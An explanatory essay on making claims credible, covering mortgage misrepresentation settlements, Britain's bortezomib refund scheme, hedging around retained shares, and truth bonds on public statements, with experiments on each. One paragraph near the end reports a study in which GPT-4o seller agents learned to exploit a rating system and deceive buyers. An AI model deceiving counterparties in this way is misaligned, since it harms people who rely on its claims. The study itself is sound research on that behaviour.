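The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) objects that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions, and so probably did not play a significant part in the crisis. That would also explain why prices did not respond. But even if the objection is right about what caused the crisis, the promises were still false.

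Piskorski and colleagues estimated in 2013 that just two kinds of misstatement could force intermediaries to buy back up to $160 billion of mortgages. The money actually recovered came mostly through lawsuits and settlements years later. JPMorgan agreed to pay $13 billion in 2013 and Bank of America $16.65 billion in 2014. These settlements with American authorities also covered other claims and included relief for borrowers. The banks' shareholders bore most of the cost.

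### Refunds when a medicine fails

A drug company can keep part of the risk by refunding the price if a patient does not respond. Britain's best-known scheme of this kind covers bortezomib, sold as Velcade, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a bone-marrow cancer. NICE, which decides whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service, first rejected the drug as too expensive. The manufacturer, Janssen-Cilag, then offered to charge only for patients who responded.

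Doctors judge the response by measuring M protein, a substance in the blood that indicates the size of the tumour. The Department of Health's *Summary of VELCADE® Response Scheme* shows that the company proposed to count a 25% fall within four cycles as a response. NICE insisted on 50%. Under NICE's *Bortezomib monotherapy for relapsed multiple myeloma* (2007), a patient whose M protein has not fallen by 50% after at most four cycles stops treatment, and the company refunds the full cost of the drug, about £12,200 for four cycles.

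The choice of threshold substantially affected the drug's value for money, which NICE measures by the cost of each additional year of life, adjusted for quality. With the 50% test and a four-cycle limit, that cost was £29,000 without refunds and £20,700 with them. Under the company's 25% test, it was £27,400 with refunds, because the NHS would have paid for weak responders without any measurable gain in the model. NICE thought its figures might be too low, but it accepted the drug with refunds and would not have accepted it without them.

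In principle, such a refund can signal quality as a warranty does, because the maker of a more effective drug pays out less. But NICE already had results from a large trial, so the company had less private information to reveal, and the refund served mainly as a price cut.

A fall in M protein is also an imperfect measure of the drug's benefit. NICE noted that it may not fully reflect the effect on life expectancy. In an early analysis of the trial, 38% of patients on bortezomib responded, compared with 18% of those on dexamethasone, an older drug. The NHS therefore pays the full price for some patients who might have responded to dexamethasone.

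The hospital has to claim the refund, and many found this difficult. For *A report into the uptake of patient access schemes in the NHS*, Williamson and Thomson (2010) surveyed hospital pharmacists about four cancer drugs. Some hospitals had missed the 60-day limit for bortezomib claims, and two missed claims could cost £24,000. For bortezomib and one other drug, in about half of the cases where the company paid, the money may not have reached the local body that had funded the drug. Only 37 of 131 hospital trusts replied, so these problems could be more or less common nationally.

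Under its own looser test, Janssen-Cilag had expected to refund at least 15% of the NHS's spending on the drug. How much it refunded is unclear. Pharmafile reports that because the terms are confidential, there is little official information about whether British schemes provide good value.

Italy has used refunds much more. According to *The Evolution of AIFA Registries to Support Managed Entry Agreements*, 60 of the 283 drug registries set up between 2005 and 2019 tied payment to results. The savings seem to have been small. A published letter, *Do the Current Performance-Based Schemes in Italy Really Work?*, calls the refunds "trifling" and says the schemes took a lot of time and money to run.

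Recent reviews describe similar problems. Al-Omar, Almuhsin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the landscape of managed entry agreements*, reviewed 96 studies of conditional deals between drug companies and health systems, including simple discounts. About four in ten mentioned inadequate data systems, and nearly as many mentioned the administrative burden. *Are MEAs Delivering on Their Promise?* (2026) reports little interest in performance-based contracts in five large European countries, where health systems use them only for advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, with very uncertain benefits. Most of these countries prefer confidential discounts and deals based on volume. A discount saves money without anyone tracking patients, but a company can offer one even if it expects the drug to perform badly.

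### How sellers escape their share

A retained share makes the seller's claim believable only if the seller bears the risk. Leland and Pyle assume that disclosure rules let investors observe the entrepreneur's stake. Without that, the founder with poor prospects could keep half the firm, sell the other half for 50, and later secretly sell the rest for another 50. The founder would end up with 100, the same as if investors had believed the claim without a retained share.

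The founder could also keep the shares and hedge by making a second investment that gains when the firm loses. Hedging undoes the signal even if the hedge itself makes no profit. It removes the burden of 20, so a founder with poor prospects who pretends otherwise ends up with 80 instead of 60, and pretending is profitable again. Honest founders also want to hedge, because it would save them the same 20. An attempt to hedge is therefore not a sign of dishonesty, and buyers need a ban that covers everyone and a way to enforce it. If anyone could hedge freely at a fair price, a founder with poor prospects would gain from pretending whatever share they kept, short of the whole firm.

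Insurance has the same effect if the insurer charges everyone the same premium. An insurer that studies the firm first and charges more if its prospects are poor restores some of the penalty, but the buyer's protection then comes from the insurer's investigation.

Borrowing can also reduce how much a sponsor stands to lose on the slice it keeps. A sponsor might set up a subsidiary to hold a slice of 5 and finance it with a loan of 4 that the sponsor doesn't guarantee. If the slice becomes worthless, the sponsor loses 1 and the lender loses 4. Buyers therefore need to know both the size of the slice and how much of the sponsor's own money is at risk.

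Finally, the person who makes the claim may not own the stake. Suppose a banker earns a bonus of 10 when a deal closes, and a false description of the loans later costs the bank 30 on the slice it kept. If the banker owns 1% of the bank, that loss costs the banker only 0.3. The bank has a good reason to want honest descriptions, but the banker still gains 9.7 if a false one closes the deal.

Paying top executives differently may not solve this. Piskorski and colleagues found in 2013 that misrepresentation was largely unrelated to measures of top managers' incentives or to the quality of a firm's risk management. The bank could instead hold back the bonuses of the people who prepare and sell the deal, and cancel them if the descriptions prove false. The delay has to be long enough for losses to appear. American house prices were still rising in 2005, so a banker whose bonus was delayed only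 a few months could have collected it before many of that year's loans went bad.

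## Money staked on public statements

A politician who makes a false claim about a rival has sold nothing, so there is no warranty to claim on and no retained share for the politician to lose. Two groups of American professors have proposed letting such speakers deposit money in advance as a bond, which they would forfeit if somebody showed that the claim was false.

In the Victorian era, the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball promised £100 to anyone who used it and still caught influenza, and deposited £1,000 at a bank to back the promise. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, the law professor Yonathan Arbel has called this the first "truth bounty". But the offer was a product warranty, because it promised payment whenever the remedy failed. The newer proposals would pay out only if the statement was false, so they suit claims about existing facts, such as how somebody voted.

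### From deposit to verdict

Arbel and Gilbert (2024), in *Truth Bounties*, propose a contract that would let people back public claims with money. For example, a candidate who advertises that her rival voted to close the county hospital could deposit 10,000 with a third party, and the ad would carry a mark indicating the deposit.

Anyone who thinks the claim is false can then challenge it. According to details quoted in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026), challenges might stay open for a year, and the challenger would pay a fee of less than 10% of the bond, subject to a minimum. If the fee is 5%, a reader who has the minutes of the hospital vote pays 500 to submit them to a panel of private arbitrators. If the panel finds the claim false, the reader wins the 10,000 bond. If it finds the claim true, or if nobody challenges the claim within the year, the candidate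 gets her money back. Readers can see whether anyone has challenged the claim and who won.

*Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem* (Van Alstyne, 2022) proposes a similar arrangement, the truth warrant. The main difference is that a random sample of ordinary people judges each challenge, and the fee covers the cost of the hearing. Both proposals make posting a bond voluntary, partly because American courts would probably strike down a compulsory one as a limit on free speech.

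### How large the bond must be

Let b be the speaker's benefit from being believed, B the bond, and d the chance that somebody challenges a false claim and the judges rule against it. A liar who posts the bond expects to gain b − dB, so the bond deters lying only if dB exceeds b. If being believed is worth 2,000 to the candidate and d is one half, the bond must be more than 4,000. If d is one tenth, it must be more than 20,000.

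As with audits, a larger penalty can make up for rarer detection. But here detection depends on whether strangers find a challenge worthwhile, not on a rate that someone sets. Suppose collecting the evidence costs a challenger 300, and even a winner does not get the 5% fee back. If the bond is B, a challenger who is certain to win gains 0.95B − 300, so nobody will challenge a bond below about 316 for the money. A larger bond therefore raises both the penalty and the chance that a liar pays it.

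Judges also make mistakes. Let e be the chance that somebody challenges a true claim and the judges wrongly condemn it. An honest speaker who posts a bond B expects to gain b − eB, and stops posting bonds once B exceeds b/e. The bond must therefore lie between b/d and b/e. The table uses a benefit b of 2,000, with d at 50% and e at 5%.

| Bond | Liar's average gain | Honest speaker's average gain | How sure a speaker must be to post it |
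|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,900 | Not at all |
| 4,000 | 0 | 1,800 | Not at all |
| 10,000 | −3,000 | 1,500 | 67% |
| 20,000 | −8,000 | 1,000 | 89% |
| 40,000 | −18,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 60,000 | −28,000 | −1,000 | Nobody posts it |

The last column covers speakers who believe a claim but could be wrong. A large bond, like a flat fine for a failed prediction, keeps people who are fairly sure and often right from speaking.

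Worse judging narrows the range of useful bonds. If d falls to 20% and e rises to 10%, only bonds between 10,000 and 20,000 work. If true and false claims are equally likely to end in a forfeit, no bond can separate honest speakers from liars. The range can also vanish if lies are worth more than truths. For example, if an invented scandal is worth 2,000 to the speaker, a dull true claim is worth only 150, and d and e are back at 50% and 5%, then deterring the lie takes a bond of more than 4,000, but the honest speaker won't post more than 3,000.

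Van Alstyne's claim that guaranteeing an honest ad costs nothing is true only if the judges never err and the speaker has no other use for the money. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up a deposit for a year costs as much as a 5% risk of a wrongful verdict. With both costs, the largest bond that an honest speaker in the table would post falls from 40,000 to 20,000. Van Alstyne would set the bond equal to the harm that a lie is likely to do. If that harm is 100,000, no honest candidate in this example will post the bond.

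A liar might also get a friend to make the first challenge and collect the money. The liar then loses 500 instead of 10,000 and is embarrassed by the verdict.

### Experiments with news headlines

In *Truth Warrants*, Nichols (2025) tested the idea in three experiments with 5,277 participants and preregistered the main analyses. In the first, 1,490 social media users decided which of 20 headlines to share. Half were true, and half were interesting. To imitate platforms that reward attention, Nichols paid participants 5 cents for sharing an interesting headline and charged them 5 cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true.

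One group could only choose whether to share a headline. A second group could also endorse it as true at no cost. A third group could endorse it too, but earned 10 cents if the headline was true and lost 10 cents if it was false. The third experiment repeated the first and third groups' conditions with 1,784 people and new headlines. The table compares the groups that could endorse headlines with those that could only share them.

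| | Change in true headlines shared | Change in false headlines shared | True headlines shared for each false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, sharing only | – | – | 0.78 |
| First experiment, free endorsement | +10 points | No clear change | 1.00 |
| First experiment, costly endorsement | +24 points | −8 points | 1.64 |
| Third experiment, sharing only | – | – | 0.70 |
| Third experiment, costly endorsement | +23 points | −12 points | 1.48 |

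The costly endorsement looks less impressive when compared with a group in the third experiment who earned nothing for sharing. Paying people to share interesting headlines raised their sharing of false ones 27 points above this group's level. The costly endorsement removed less than half of that increase, leaving the sharing of false headlines 16 points above the unpaid group's level.

Participants with the costly option also shared fewer falsehoods without endorsing them. In the first experiment, each person saw five headlines that were false but interesting. On average, the costly group shared 1.40 of these without an endorsement and the free group shared 1.95, although each such share earned 5 cents in both groups. Nichols interprets this as a spillover effect, with the chance to stake money making people care more about accuracy in general. Part of the difference may instead come from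 people in the costly group endorsing false headlines they believed, but this can't explain all of it, because that group also shared fewer false headlines in total.

These endorsements were more attractive than a real bond because they paid a bonus if the headline was true. Someone who thought a headline had an 80% chance of being true could expect to gain 6 cents by endorsing it. With a real bond of 10 cents, a speaker whose claim is true only gets the deposit back, so the same person would lose 2 cents on average, before counting any benefit from readers' trust. The experiments can't show how much of the 24-point rise came from the bonus and how much from the risk of a loss.

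No jury or challenger took part either. Nichols had already classified the headlines using fact-checking sites and established news outlets, so endorsing a false headline always lost money and endorsing a true one never did. In the terms of the bond condition, d was 100% and e was zero.

### What readers believed

In the second experiment, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of headlines on a scale of 1 to 7. Some headlines had a label saying that another person had shared them, or had shared and endorsed them as true. Without a label, true headlines scored 5.05 on average. A free endorsement raised this to 5.21 and a costly one to 5.41. But both kinds of endorsement also made readers somewhat more likely to believe false headlines, raising their score from about 2.1 to 2.4.

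In the third experiment, people rated headlines after using the endorsements themselves. A costly endorsement again made true headlines more believable, by 0.29 points, but had no clear effect on false ones. Nichols suggests that practice helps readers interpret the signal. In both experiments, endorsements had no detectable effect on the beliefs of strong Democrats and Republicans, although the option to stake money improved what they shared.

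A bond can make a false claim more credible until somebody challenges the claim successfully. A candidate could post a bond on a lie in the last week of a campaign, win the election and lose the money months later. Winning office may be worth far more to her than any bond she would have to post.

### Bonds compared with seller ratings

A draft paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), compares bonds with reputation scores in an online shopping game. In a total of 5,208 rounds, 250 Americans bought from sellers that were computer programs. Half of the buyers saw only each seller's ratings, while the other half used a market where sellers could also post a bond.

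Every ad claimed high quality. A high-quality product cost 6 to make and was worth 14 to the buyer, while a low-quality one cost 2 and was worth 6. Products sold for 10, or for 12 with a bond. The bond was 8, the difference in value to the buyer between a high-quality and a low-quality product. A buyer who felt cheated could pay a small fee to challenge the seller, and an "oracle" that always ruled correctly decided the case.

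In the paper's version of the bond condition, a lie is unprofitable only if the bond exceeds the price minus the production cost, divided by the chance that the seller loses the bond. For a low-quality product sold at 12, the bond must exceed 10 even if buyers catch every lie. The bond of 8 left a cheat with a profit of 2, but lying under a bond was still a mistake because an honest seller with a bond earned 6. But a cheat who sold without a bond earned 8, so honesty was the better strategy only if buyers avoided products without bonds.

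In the market that allowed bonds, buyers avoided sellers without one. A seller with a bond sold 0.31 more units per round than a seller without, and each extra point of net rating added 0.16. Two extra points would therefore have raised sales about as much as a bond did. The paper concludes that a bond is nearly twice as effective as a reputation score, but that is true only when a bond is compared with a single point.

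Much of the gap also came from lower sales by sellers without bonds. The paper's estimates imply the following averages. The sales figures are for a seller with a neutral rating.

| | Units sold per round | Round of first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Market with ratings only | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| Market with bonds, seller posts one | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| Market with bonds, seller does not | 0.19 | 6.6 |

Total sales were 11.4% lower in the market with bonds, and buyers there ended up worse off. One reason is that products with bonds cost 20% more while buyers' budgets stayed the same. Some buyers also challenged true claims, hoping to win the bond, and lost their fees. The sellers followed scripts, such as staying honest until the last round, so the experiment shows how buyers respond to bonds but not whether bonds make human sellers more honest.

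*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar market in which copies of the language model GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. The sellers could choose what quality to make, what to advertise and whether to post a bond. With ratings alone, sellers learned to exploit the system's weaknesses, and adding bonds reduced deception. Ratings stop deterring sellers who have no future sales to protect. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site. A bond can still deter a seller who is about to leave, provided that the buyer can challenge in time. But Lei and colleagues also assumed perfect judging.

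### Who judges, and what counts as false

None of these experiments tested the hardest part of the proposals, reaching a verdict that people accept. Van Alstyne argues that partisans would find it harder to discredit a random jury than a permanent fact-checking body. One institution would define what counts as a false ad, juries would apply the definition, and platforms would enforce the verdicts, so nobody would judge their own case. Nichols cites studies in which groups of ordinary people were about as accurate as experts at judging news. Some Chinese companies, including the food delivery service Meituan, already let juries of users settle complaints.

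Larger juries help if jurors make independent mistakes. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. But if the public is evenly divided and jurors vote for their own party's side, the verdict is as likely to be wrong as right, however many jurors there are. If people also challenge true and false claims equally often, a bond of any size deters true claims as much as false ones.

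According to an article from AEI, an American think tank, ordinary people may be unable to judge whether a claim is "materially misleading", which is the likely legal standard. Retired judges would be more credible but expensive, and subject experts may be biased. Many people might also see the whole system as another attempt by an elite to define fake news. Van Alstyne replies to such objections that no procedure can establish truth with certainty, and that critics should compare bonds with what platforms do now. Partisans would have to agree on the procedure before they knew the verdict. That may be realistic for two parties who sign a contract, but a verdict on a public claim also has to convince readers who never agreed to the procedure.

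Some claims are accurate but misleading. Van Alstyne cites an ad noting that Joe Biden, as vice-president, pressed for a Ukrainian prosecutor's dismissal while his son sat on the board of a Ukrainian company. The ad implied that Biden was protecting the company, but according to Van Alstyne, he wanted the prosecutor removed for failing to pursue corruption. Van Alstyne would refund half the bond for a half-truth, using a sliding scale like those of existing fact-checkers. If a half-truth was worth 2,000 to the candidate and had a 50% chance of being condemned, deterring it would then take a bond of more than 8,000, twice the bond needed to deter an outright lie with the same value and odds.

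Speakers can also avoid losing a bond by being vague. AEI gives the example of "democracy is doomed", which may stir an audience but gives a jury little to check. Bonds are therefore most useful for specific claims, and a speaker could post one on a narrow fact but not on the larger insinuation.

### Rich speakers and nuisance challenges

A company that gains 10 million from a false claim about its product will willingly forfeit a bond of 10,000. Van Alstyne proposes raising the required bond each time a speaker loses one, until the speaker stops lying. This works only if the speaker can't start again under another name.

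An honest speaker with savings of 1,000 cannot post a bond of 10,000 from those savings. Nichols suggests making the bond proportional to the audience. At one cent per reader, someone with 200 readers would deposit 2, and a newspaper with a million would deposit 10,000. Michael Gilbert, Arbel's co-author, suggests that publishers could pay an insurer to cover their bonds. At the error rates in the earlier table, a fair premium on a bond of 10,000 would be 500 for an honest publisher and 5,000 for a liar. But if the insurer charges both the same, most of the penalty for lying disappears, as it does when a seller insures a retained share.

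Bonds can also attract challengers who hope to win by luck. Suppose judges wrongly condemn one in ten of the true claims that come before them. Someone who pays a fee of 500 to challenge a true claim backed by a bond of 10,000 would then win 1,000 on average. To deter such challenges, the fee, as a percentage of the bond, has to be higher than the judges' error rate. A fee of 15% would be enough here, but people with good evidence would also have to find 1,500 before the hearing. Arbel and Gilbert recognise this trade-off and would set the amount based on experience.

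### Claims without a bond

If bonds became common, people might stop believing claims made without one. Van Alstyne welcomes this, reasoning that an author who refuses a free guarantee is probably lying. Econlib (2016) makes a similar case for prizes that anyone can win by proving the speaker wrong. If such prizes were normal, an accusation without one would mainly discredit the accuser.

As with silence about a product's quality, this inference is sound only if honest people could easily have posted the bond. Some can't afford it, and others distrust the judges or are only fairly sure of their facts. A whistleblower may be unable to defend a true claim without exposing a source. In the shopping game, a seller with a neutral rating and no bond sold half as much as in the market where bonds didn't exist, which shows how much a mistaken inference could hurt an honest seller. News readers in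 Nichols's experiments reacted differently. Those who knew that costly endorsements were available gave about the same accuracy ratings to headlines that someone had merely shared as to headlines with no label.

That spares honest speakers who post no bond, but it also means liars lose little by not posting one. A reader commenting on the Econlib post argues that the audience for malicious lies doesn't care whether they are true. Gilbert concedes that bonds can't help people who only want to hear their own views repeated, but expects bonds to help readers who want the truth and can't tell which sources are reliable.

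Arbel and Gilbert set up a nonprofit, Pledged, to put the idea into practice. Gilbert describes a chicken-and-egg problem, since speakers have little reason to post bonds until readers recognise and trust bonds. Van Alstyne suggests a legal change that would give advertisers a reason to post them anyway. Publishers and platforms would be liable for false ads by default, but they would have to carry any ad whose author posted a bond, and liability for that ad would pass to the author. Candidates could then use a bond to reach an audience that a publisher would otherwise deny them, even if readers ignored the bond.
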